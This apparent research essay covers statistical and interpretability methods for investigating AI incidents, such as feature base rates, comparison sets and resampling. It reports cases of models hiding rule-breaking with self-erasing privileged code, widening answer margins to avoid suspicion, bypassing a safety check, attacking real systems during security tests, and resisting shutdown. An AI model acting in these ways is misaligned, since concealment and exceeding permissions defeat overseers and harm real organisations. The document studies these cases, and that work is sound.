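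A rule written after an incident can still favour a particular answer if the case manager knows from experience which layer tends to produce dramatic labels. A company could avoid much of this bias by adopting a standard rule before any incident occurs and requiring written reasons for every departure from it. The standard rule would sometimes suit a case badly. If it specified analysing the model at the delete command, but the important computation happened 200 tokens earlier, the analysis would find nothing of interest.

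Analysts therefore need freedom to explore as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its framework because that work is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. An analyst who notices something odd outside the rule should report it under a separate heading that says how it was found. An entry might read, "After examining 40 features at six tokens, we noticed that a feature we call 'concealment' was active at the file name. We chose it after reading the transcript and have not tested it on other cases." The investigation of the Russian replies also began with an unexpected observation, and the researchers had to look outside the model to trace the replies to a fault in the data.

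## Comparing the incident with benign outputs

Suppose the company follows such a rule, and the "concealment" feature is third on the list for the delete command. The analyst has chosen the feature fairly, but still has to decide how strongly its activity suggests that the agent was hiding its mistake. That depends on how often the feature is active when an agent deletes files and hides nothing.

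### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for inferring a mental state from brain activity associated with it. For example, the amygdala is often active when people are afraid, but it is also active in many other states, so activity there does not establish fear. The draft report on the deleted log contains the same kind of inference. Text about concealment activates the feature and the feature was active, so the analyst concluded that the agent was concealing something.

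Such an inference can be strong or weak, and the likelihood ratio measures which. Here it is the probability that the feature is active in a concealing deletion, divided by the probability that it is active in a harmless one. Investigators combine it with the odds they would have given before looking inside the model:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The following numbers are invented. Before examining the model, the investigators put the odds that the agent deleted the log to hide its mistake at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The "concealment" feature is active in 90% of deletions that conceal something and in 6% of the company's ordinary transcripts. Finding the feature active in the incident therefore multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.06 = 15, raising them to 15 to 4, a probability of about 79%, which many readers would consider enough to settle the motive.

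The analyst then looks at harmless deletions and finds the feature active in 60% of them. The ratio is now only 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, so the odds are 1.5 to 4 and the probability is about 27%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deletions like this one, 200 conceal something, and the feature is active in 180 of those. If the feature is also active in 6% of the 800 harmless deletions, or 48, then 180 of the 228 deletions where it is active conceal something. If it is active in 60% of the harmless deletions, or 480, then only 180 of 660 do.

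The second calculation is correct because the prior odds of 1 to 4 already account for the log deletion. Most ordinary transcripts contain no deletion, so comparing the incident with them counts the deletion as evidence twice. Suppose one ordinary transcript in ten contains a harmless deletion, and the feature is active in 60% of those and in none of the others. It is then active in 6% of all ordinary transcripts, the figure used in the first calculation. The ratio of 15 is therefore a factor of 1.5 for concealment multiplied by a factor of ten for the deletion, which is not in dispute.

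The 90% figure is harder to obtain than the 60% because confirmed cases of an agent concealing a mistake are rare. Researchers would probably have to stage them, and staged concealment may differ from the spontaneous kind. The company can still calculate an upper limit without any confirmed cases, because a feature can't be active in more than 100% of concealing deletions. With a harmless rate of 60%, the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 and the probability at most 29%.

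An inactive feature is also evidence. In the same example, its ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, which would reduce the probability from 20% to about 6%. That calculation relies heavily on the 90% figure, though, and in the secret-role game most features labelled as deception stayed inactive while models lied.

### Building the comparison set

A benign comparison set should resemble the incident in every respect that could affect the feature, apart from the alleged concealment. For the deleted log, the main ones are these:

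| What to match | What the feature may otherwise be responding to |
|---|---|
| Task: the engineer asked for disk space | Deleting files, or acting without being asked |
| Tools: the agent typed commands on a server | Server commands in general |
| Wording: similar requests and file names | Words such as "audit" or "private" |
| Length: a similar amount of text before the deletion | The stage of the work, or simply having more chances to be active |
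| Model version: the same saved model | Changes that later training made to the feature |

Length matters most when the analyst records the highest activity anywhere in a transcript. If each stretch of 1,000 tokens has an independent 1% chance of exceeding a threshold, a 20,000-token transcript has about an 18% chance of exceeding it at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). A long incident would therefore look unusual next to short clean-ups even if nothing unusual had happened in it.

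The most informative harmless cases are those that look like misconduct. For the deleted log, these would include transcripts in which the agent made a mistake, told the engineer about it and later deleted the log, or in which the engineer asked it to delete that file. If the "concealment" feature is as active in these transcripts as in the incident, it is probably responding to the combination of a mistake and a log. Investigators could not discover this from a comparison set of only routine clean-ups.

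Someone also has to check that the transcripts labelled harmless really are harmless, which is difficult because successful concealment is hard to notice. Suppose a feature is active in 90% of concealing deletions and only 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 18. If one in ten of the transcripts labelled harmless involves undetected concealment, the measured rate rises to 13.5% and the ratio falls below 7. This error favours the agent because it makes an active feature look like weaker evidence of concealment, and it lowers the ratio most for the features that are best at detecting concealment.

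Having built the set, the analyst should count independent transcripts. Suppose the 90% came from 18 of 20 staged deletions and the 60% from 24 of 40 harmless ones. An approximate 95% interval for the likelihood ratio is

exp(ln 1.5 ± 1.96 × √(1/18 − 1/20 + 1/24 − 1/40)),

or about 1.1 to 2.0. The probability of concealment is then somewhere between 22% and 33%, if we accept the prior odds. The company should publish this range, and should state the ratio separately from the prior so that a reader who started with different odds can redo the sum.

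An analyst who measured 500 tokens in each of the 40 harmless transcripts would have 20,000 measurements. Treating them as independent would make a rate of 60% seem accurate to within one percentage point. But tokens from the same transcript share a subject and often a sentence, so the extra measurements add far less information than independent ones would. Transcripts can also be related. If the 40 came from four projects, ten from each, and the correlation within a project was 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 40 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 7 independent transcripts.

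### Too few matches, or matches that are too close

Incidents are often unusual, so good matches may be scarce. Suppose the company finds only eight harmless deletions of a log that recorded a mistake, and the feature is active in three. The 95% interval for the harmless rate runs from about 14% to 69%. Even if the 90% were exact, the probability of concealment could be from 24% to 62%, so the comparison hasn't settled much.

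If the feature is inactive in all of 30 harmless deletions, its true rate of activation in such deletions could still be close to 10%, by a common rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of cases. The data therefore support a ratio of about 9 or more, rather than an infinite one.

The company can enlarge the set by loosening the matching criteria one step at a time. It might report the rate for the eight closest cases, then for all harmless deletions of logs, then for all harmless deletions. If the rate barely changes, the larger groups are probably safe to use. If it rises as the matches get closer, using the larger groups would make the evidence of concealment look stronger than it is.

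Investigators can also make new cases, for instance by editing the incident transcript so that the database change succeeds and running the model on the result. These cases match the incident very closely, but edited transcripts can contain odd details that real ones wouldn't, and the model may respond to those details.

Matching too closely causes the opposite problem. Suppose agents that conceal mistakes tend to write something like "no need to mention this" before deleting the file. If the analyst accepts only apparently harmless transcripts that contain the same phrase, many of them will also involve concealment, and a feature that detects concealment will seem useless. Investigators should match on circumstances fixed before the agent made its choice, such as the request, the tools and the earlier events, and not on things the agent did because of that choice.

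In the extreme case, the harmless transcript is identical to the incident up to the delete command. The same model reading the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, so up to that point no feature can be more active in one transcript than in the other. An analyst using such a close match has to measure something other than how active the features are.

### The features reported for Claude Mythos Preview

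In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how researchers searched the model's training transcripts for signs of bad behaviour. They began with features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and added others they had noticed while reading particular transcripts.

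The researchers recorded the highest activity a feature reached in each sampled transcript and flagged the transcript if this value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based program sorted these transcripts into clusters. The researchers discarded clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour and read the worst clusters themselves.

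This is a reasonable way to find transcripts worth reading. If the calibration set is representative, each feature will flag about 10,000 transcripts in every million. When Anthropic separately monitored its programming tool, Claude Code, it found clear cover-ups in fewer than one transcript in a million. If cover-ups were equally rare in training, almost every transcript that a concealment feature flagged would be a false alarm that somebody had to remove.

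But the filtering also removes the harmless cases that an investigator needs to count. The remaining transcripts would combine a suspicious action with a feature that has a sinister label no matter how often that feature was active in innocent work. Anthropic's description of the method also omits the contents of the calibration set, so readers can't judge how well it matched the flagged transcripts in task or length.

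One flagged transcript resembles the log case. The model had to make a change that involved deleting files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While the model considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic's researchers worried that rewarding the model here could teach it to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally wrong. That concern would be easier to assess if they had reported how often the same feature is active when the model overwrites files with permission.

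Anthropic's most serious inference concerns earlier versions of the model that covered up rule-breaking. In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the clean-up. In another case, the model accidentally saw the answer to a problem it was meant to solve. It submitted that answer but widened the margin of error so the result wouldn't look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so. Anthropic concludes from features like these that the models were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where the text left this ambiguous.

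The conclusion may be right. In the second case, the model wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which is already good evidence of concealment. A feature for avoiding suspicion would probably be active on such words in any transcript, so its activation adds little evidence. The text is less clear in the first case, because the model left a comment saying the clean-up would keep later file comparisons tidy, which the researchers accept is technically plausible. The feature could add more evidence there, but how much depends on how often it is active when a model tidies up for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's analysis doesn't report how often any of the features it cites in these two cases are active during ordinary behavior.

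The researchers made an informal comparison within the second transcript. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search that accidentally turned up the answer, which suggests that such features were not active throughout. However, only the later text was about a leaked answer, so the change of subject could also explain the difference.

Anthropic interpreted similar features more cautiously in a third case, where a safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model planned how to get around the check, but the activation verbalizer described the model as regarding its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of bypassing a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong. The self-erasing code could be interpreted similarly.

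To study destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked the model to delete, Anthropic compared the steps before a destructive command with the steps before a harmless pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts. The researchers measured emotion vectors, which are directions derived from stories about characters feeling a particular emotion, and persona vectors, which represent traits such as being cautious. Vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" were on average more active before destructive commands than before the pauses, and vectors for negative emotions and careful thinking were less active.

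An investigator looking for signs of guilt would probably not have thought to report "peaceful". Steering experiments supported the finding, since adding the positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common. But the control consisted of moments when the model stopped to think, so it differed from the destructive cases in two ways: the model was doing no harm, and it was pausing rather than acting. A second control of harmless commands would help separate these differences.

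### Suspecting a test, in tests and in real use

Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers applied a verbalizer to Mythos Preview at the start of each turn in simulated safety tests, excluding tests that openly mentioned evaluation. They found signs of evaluation awareness, written or internal, in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, they examined about 2,700 turns from 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code and found signs in only seven.

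The rate per turn was therefore about 29 times as high in tests as in real use, but turns from the same conversation are not independent observations. Counted by conversation, about 29% of the tests contained some awareness of being tested that the model had not put into words. The seven turns from real use came from at most seven of the 465 transcripts, or 1.5%. The rate was still at least 19 times as high in tests, although the test conversations may have been longer, which would have given the verbalizer more chances to mention a test.

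The difference in subject matter is a more serious problem. The safety tests involved threats of shutdown, dangerous requests and users in distress, while the control involved programming. A verbalizer might describe any sufficiently dramatic conversation as a test, just as "concealment" might respond to any deletion. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

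Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a harder control. Their study of Claude Opus 4.6 included real conversations that filters had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. These conversations resemble safety tests more closely than programming does. Measured awareness was low in all the real traffic, including the flagged conversations, which is better evidence that the verbalizer responds to something about tests in particular.

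The researchers' control for programming was only 50 Claude Code transcripts. Two of them (4%) seemed to show evaluation awareness, but both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbalizer's output presumably reflected that topic. The researchers treated 4% as the approximate background rate and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. With so few transcripts, however, the 95% interval for the background rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from real use.

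In a closer comparison, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural while keeping the task the same. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower after rewriting in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. The subject matter can't easily explain the reductions, because the task stayed the same.

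Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as relative and do not claim that a reading of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. An investigator could therefore use it to say that an incident transcript looks more like a test to the model than similar real work does, but not to say how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The results also suggest that if a company writes its own harmless transcripts for comparison, the model may treat them as tests, and features that differ between these and the incident may have nothing to do with concealment.

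### What activates OpenAI's persona feature

The "misaligned persona" feature came from a well-matched comparison, but of models rather than outputs. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper on the feature, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, such as health and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers to them. The copies trained on correct answers show how ordinary training on the subject affects each feature, so any further difference in the copies trained on incorrect answers is probably due to the errors.

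The researchers started with 2.1 million features, kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most in the badly trained models, and used steering to find the ten that most strongly influenced misbehaviour. The rise in the persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. But the researchers measured this rise relative to the original model and usually averaged it over 44 prompts. An investigator cannot learn from it how often the feature is active in a single harmless transcript, and an agent's developer may not have a suitable earlier version for comparison.

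Much of the text that activates the feature is harmless to read or write. OpenAI's published examples include a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War joking about shooting at crowds, and a story in which a girl plots to trap Harry Potter into marriage. A model helping a historian or a novelist could activate the feature strongly without being misaligned. Wang and colleagues call the same feature the "toxic persona", a name that would sound even worse in an incident report.

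The other nine features on their list show how poorly a feature's label can predict its effect. Several represent sarcasm or satire, and others scathing reviews, understatement and first-person narrative. Adding any of them to GPT-4o made it more likely to give malicious answers, yet an investigator searching for sinister labels would pass over "first person narrative". In further work on models that had learned to cheat at programming, Wang and colleagues found a "deception" feature that is highly active in conversations where one character lies to another, which would include an ordinary scene from a play.

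The persona feature can also become more active before any misbehaviour appears. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, its activity had already risen substantially, but the models still scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest using the feature as an early warning, which seems sensible for a developer deciding what to inspect. For an investigator, the result also means that a model can show raised activity and still pass the test.

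The researchers describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, could reproduce it easily and had prompts ready for measuring it. An incident investigator usually knows what the bad behaviour was, but may not be able to reproduce it easily or have prompts ready for measuring it.

### Two answers to the same prompt

OpenAI's later method needs only one model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) used prompts that a model sometimes answered badly and sometimes acceptably. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

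Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the features have exactly the same activity in that prompt. The researchers therefore compared each feature's estimated effect on the two answers. Let a be the activations at a token of the prompt, ā their average over many other prompts, and d the feature's direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the log-probability of the bad and the good answer. The difference in estimated effect is

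Δ = ((a − ā) · d) × ((g₁ − g₂) · d),

which they averaged over tokens and pairs. The first factor is how far the feature's activity departs from normal, and the second is how much more an increase in it would favour the bad answer than the good one. A feature that encourages both answers equally scores zero, however active it is.

Steering experiments supported the method. More of the 100 features with the largest Δ could increase or reduce the bad behaviour when steered, compared with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one.

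The top feature was the same in both studies, although giving malicious answers and agreeing too readily with a user seem like very different faults. It activates most on long, sometimes emotional arguments about policy and government. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered a model with it, the output became aggressive and incendiary, so they named it the "provocative" feature. Its influence on both faults is well supported, but its presence would not help an investigator decide which had occurred, and it also activates on political writing, most of which shows neither fault.

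In the log case, investigators could run the agent repeatedly from just before the delete command and compare runs that delete the log with runs that keep it. This would control for the task, the tools and everything the model had read. The comparison works only if the agent sometimes keeps the log. It would also be about the choice to delete the log, which an agent could make for several reasons, so a large Δ for "concealment" would not be enough to show that the label is correct.

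### A bias measure that tracked the prompt

A badly matched comparison can mislead even when the measurement is very consistent. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a method for locating social bias in attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. The method gives a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counts answers that pick a group as unfair and refusals to choose as fair. It treats heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones as responsible for the bias.

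The fair and unfair answers mostly came from different prompts. When one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, had to answer directly, 80% of its answers were unfair, compared with 22.5% when it first reasoned step by step. The direct answers were also much shorter. Alam scored the heads again using only answer length, and the resulting map had a correlation of −0.95 with the bias map, so the method seemed to have been measuring length.

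Alam tested this by asking the same 60 questions with four different prompts, including one that requested a single short sentence and one that requested a long explanation. Across all the answers, the heads' scores still appeared to depend on length. Among the answers to the short-sentence prompt, however, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation across all the answers. Before the experiment, Alam had predicted that the scores would track length and have almost no correlation with fairness. Alam reported that the predictions about fairness failed.

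An analyst who had noticed only the difference in length would have matched the answers on length and kept the wrong explanation. Matching on the prompt removes the largest influence, but 59 of the 60 answers to the short-sentence prompt still fitted a pattern: unfair answers named a social group and fair ones did not. The scores rose with unfairness, but they might equally have reflected the mention of a group. Switching off the selected heads also did not make the models' answers fairer.

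The study used two fairly small models and far fewer questions than the original method, so the 64% is not an estimate for other tools. But investigators of the deleted log could easily face the same difficulty. If every concealing deletion in their data follows a mistake and no harmless one does, they can't tell a feature for concealment from a feature for mistakes, however many such transcripts they collect. They would need transcripts that contain one without the other, such as ones where the agent reports its mistake before deleting the log.

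## Testing the explanation against its rivals

Comparison sets are limited to what agents happen to have done. Investigators who still have the model can also change the incident and see whether the behaviour changes. They do this by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, with or without edits. Suppose the company edits the transcript so that the agent has already told the engineer about the botched database change. If the agent deletes the log just as often, hiding the mistake was probably not its reason.

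Anthropic used resampling in 2026 to study the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It published two accounts of the incidents about six weeks apart, and in the second it withdrew part of its earlier explanation.

### Two accounts of the same incidents

Each model's task in the exercises was to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the models had been told they had no internet access and believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. The report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model in a test).

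The July account criticised Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious software package, for how far it went. It also called it somewhat encouraging that an unreleased research model, the newest of the three involved, was the only one to stop after recognising a real target. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

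In September, Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model tends to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

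### What the models did when the evidence changed

The September researchers tested whether Mythos 5 would have held back if the internet had looked more real. They reran the model from two points, one soon after it got online and one just before it committed to uploading the package. They edited or added a tool output to make the internet look more real in some runs and more simulated in others, and they left a third set unedited. Each run lasted five turns. A Claude model generated the responses to Mythos 5's actions, and an AI grader classified those actions.

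Editing the evidence Mythos 5 saw changed what it wrote far more than what it did. At the later point, evidence that its target was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whatever evidence it saw. At the earlier point, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%.

A blunter edit did change Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task also made the model stop, but the effect weakened within three turns. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it came three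 turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. The reminder may also have had less effect just because more text followed it. Researchers could separate these explanations by inserting the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder.

At least four explanations of Mythos 5's behaviour are worth considering. It may have honestly mistaken the internet for a simulation and been willing to stop if corrected. It may have held a biased belief, accepting that the internet was simulated because that let it continue. It may have been indifferent to whether the internet was real. Or it may have been pretending, writing that the internet was simulated despite recognising that it was real. The table compares these explanations with four of Anthropic's findings. The ratings are rough and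 are not Anthropic's.

| Finding | Honest mistake | Biased belief | Indifference | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints of reality changed its words but not its actions | Poor fit | Possible | Good fit | Possible |
| A flat statement that the host was real stopped the original plan | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers described as private, against 13% otherwise | Poor fit | Possible | Possible | Good fit |
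| Fresh instances mostly judged the same tool outputs to be real | Possible | Good fit | Possible | Good fit |

Biased belief is the only explanation that fits none of the evidence poorly, but partly because it is so flexible. If the hints had stopped the model, researchers could have said that its bias was mild. Defenders of the pretence explanation could similarly say that the flat statement stopped the model by taking away its excuse.

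Asking the model about real-world harm at many points in the transcript gives better evidence of bias. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged a possible real impact in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to around 15% by about action 250 and later approached zero, although the model kept finding signs that the internet was real. Those signs should have increased an honest investigator's doubts. The share jumped back to about 40% after the software replaced the earlier transcript with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated text had been keeping it low.

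Resampling also made the research model's decision to stop look much less encouraging. When the researchers reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

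When the researchers replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, the research model never backed off. They also wrote the opening words of its reasoning. It backed off in every run when they wrote that the target was real, in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when they wrote something neutral. The neutral words served as an important control. They raised the rate from 5.5% without supplying any evidence, so merely interrupting the model's reasoning may make it more cautious, but that can't explain a rise to 100%.

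The researchers made other edits to test whether the research model was determined to attack or just unable to leave an impossible task. Its intended target had gone offline, and its instructions included no way to give up. When the researchers added a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it in every run within four turns of discovering the problem. At a later point, after the model had debated whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns in only 40% of runs. This is good evidence that the lack of an exit contributed to the incident, and it gives the company a specific problem to fix.

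The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had written that its target was a real company, so the test was whether it would respond to more evidence that the company was real or to evidence that it lacked permission. In the unedited runs, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A message from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

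The rival explanations predicted different results, and the experiment favoured the permission explanation over the realism one. But it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 had believed it was authorised. The model may never have considered the matter, since its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked, 75% of its answers said it was authorised, but when they asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it was not authorised.

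### What the internal measurements added

All the findings above come from what the models wrote and did. The researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal activity to see whether it had doubts it did not write down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

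This difference may reflect hidden doubt about the simulation. It may also reflect the kind of sentence, because a statement about what kind of environment one is in is usually a guess, even when it is worded confidently. Anthropic does not say which features it matched the control on. A strict control would use sentences in which the model firmly answered another open question, such as which password was likely to work.

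The researchers also applied an activation verbalizer to 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the verbalizer's description contained a signal that something was real, although the nearby text contained neither the word "real" nor any doubt about the simulation. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description was of a real one that had loaded. "Real" might mean that the page was on the public internet, or only that it had loaded properly instead of showing an error.

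The assessment doesn't report how often "real" appears in comparable descriptions from transcripts where the environment was simulated. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incident to test its newer models, and those transcripts could provide this base rate. If it were also 19% there, the finding would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

The researchers also looked for rationalisation, where the model invents reasons to do what it has already decided on. They generated five sets of descriptions for each answer and counted the answer if at least three sets each contained ten or more tokens with signs of rationalisation. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and the environment simulated, 103 (4%) met this standard. The verbalizer may again have only been restating the text.

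In 210 answers, the research model said it would not attack real targets but continued with the task, and ten of these answers showed stable signs of rationalisation. As a control, the researchers used answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and they found no reliable signal in those. They don't give the size of this control group, but the question that produced the 210 answers produced only 15 others in which the model said it would not attack real targets. If those 15 were the whole control and had the same underlying rate of 10 in 210, there would be a 48% chance of finding nothing. Answers in which the model stops also contain fewer arguments for continuing, so a verbalizer that merely restated the text would produce the same difference.

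Anthropic treats the internal evidence about Mythos 5 as inconclusive by itself and as only a weak sign that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. That seems right, and Anthropic's main conclusions would hold without this evidence. Its conclusion that the models were reckless is based on what they did, and its conclusion that they reasoned in a biased way is based mostly on their written reasoning, their answers and the comparison with fresh instances. The internal evidence matters mainly for the further suggestion that Mythos 5 did not sincerely hold the belief it professed.

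The researchers say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most because people have the most experience with them, and are less certain about resampling and interpretability. This order is surprising because the company was correcting an account that relied on what a model said. Resampling has its own problems, such as invented tool responses and a transcript already full of bad behaviour, but it gives more direct evidence of what would have changed a model's actions than the model's own explanation does.

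### Is the second account open to narrative selection?

The September account could also be an example of narrative selection. Its researchers knew the outcome and knew that the earlier account had been too generous. They chose the points to resample, the edits to make and the questions to ask, and they do not mention fixing any of these choices in advance.

Some of the investigators' evidence is weak. They quote passages in which Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, and suggest that these may indicate a broader indifference. They found five such passages in a transcript of more than 1,800 actions, and acknowledge that none occurred while the model was considering something harmful. They also asked the model, after it had seen evidence that its environment was real, whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged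 a possible impact in 17% of runs, compared with 10% at baseline, but the error bars overlap.

At least one of the follow-up questions was leading. The researchers told the research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs that the situation was real, then asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least partly every time. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might have conceded even if its reasoning had been fair. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own transcript, so the questions don't make every model agree automatically. Still, asking the same questions about a transcript with fair reasoning would have been a useful control.

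The term "biased reasoning" also covers a wide range of behavior. When the researchers looked for milder examples in Mythos 5's training, they counted guessing what an answer key contained and inventing an excuse to give up. These may have little in common with treating the real internet as a simulation, and the search found no single root cause.

Anthropic raises another explanation, that the model learned to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. Many training tasks really are simulated, so this assumption would usually be right. It would be a statistical bias, but the model would not be adopting it in order to continue. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a task that the model can complete only by recognising that the internet is real. A model with the learned assumption should still call the internet simulated, whereas a model that believes whatever lets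 it continue should call it real. Anthropic's assessment does not include such a test.

The September account has several protections against selective reporting. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, reported internal analyses that found nothing, admitted that its researchers sometimes disagreed, and engaged the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently. The account's conclusion is also more embarrassing for Anthropic than "operational failure" would be, though that doesn't make it correct.

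A separate incident provides a test on material that Anthropic did not choose. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, some AI agents that the institute was testing in July 2026 took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

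An honest mistake about a simulation is a poor explanation for this, and recklessness is a better one. Plain statements about reality evidently do not always stop this model, which also limits what anyone can infer from the single line that stopped the package upload. But Kumari notes that even here the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. AISI's technical paper, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people.

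### When the same evidence fits several mechanisms

Non-identifiability means that the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More evidence of the same kind will not help choose between them. Measuring the "concealment" feature at the delete command in a thousand more reruns would make the measurement more precise, but it would not show whether the feature caused the deletion or only accompanied it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two sources of this problem, which need different remedies.

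Underspecification occurs when the observations fit more than one explanation. A probe for concealment and a probe for mistakes might give identical scores on every transcript the company has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations researchers accept, for instance by preferring simple ones. This leaves fewer candidates, but a simple explanation can still be wrong, so it is more useful to find new cases where the candidates predict different results.

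Overdetermination occurs when several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose the agent has one circuit for hiding mistakes and another for clearing old logs, and either would lead it to delete the log. With both intact, it deletes the log in 90% of runs. Suppressing the hiding circuit alone lowers the rate to 88%, suppressing the clearing circuit alone lowers it to 89%, and suppressing both lowers it to 10%. An investigator who tested only the hiding circuit would wrongly conclude that the agent had no mechanism for hiding its mistake.

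In real networks, other components can compensate when one is suppressed, which researchers call the hydra effect. Investigators who get no result from suppressing one component should therefore suppress plausible alternatives too, separately and together. Ten components have 1,023 possible combinations, so investigators will have to choose which ones to test.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

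A 2025 study of a different behaviour shows how much a few well-chosen edits can achieve. The research group Palisade had reported that AI models sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda considered a more ordinary explanation, that the models' instructions conflicted and didn't make clear which took priority.

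In the researchers' version of Palisade's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems and ran a command to request each new one. After the third request, a message warned that the next would shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the next request. Saving its work first counted as non-compliance, so their non-compliance figures do not measure sabotage alone.

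With the original instructions, the model allowed the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions warned it about a possible shutdown and told it to comply. In the remaining runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. The researchers then stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and the model complied in all 1,000 runs.

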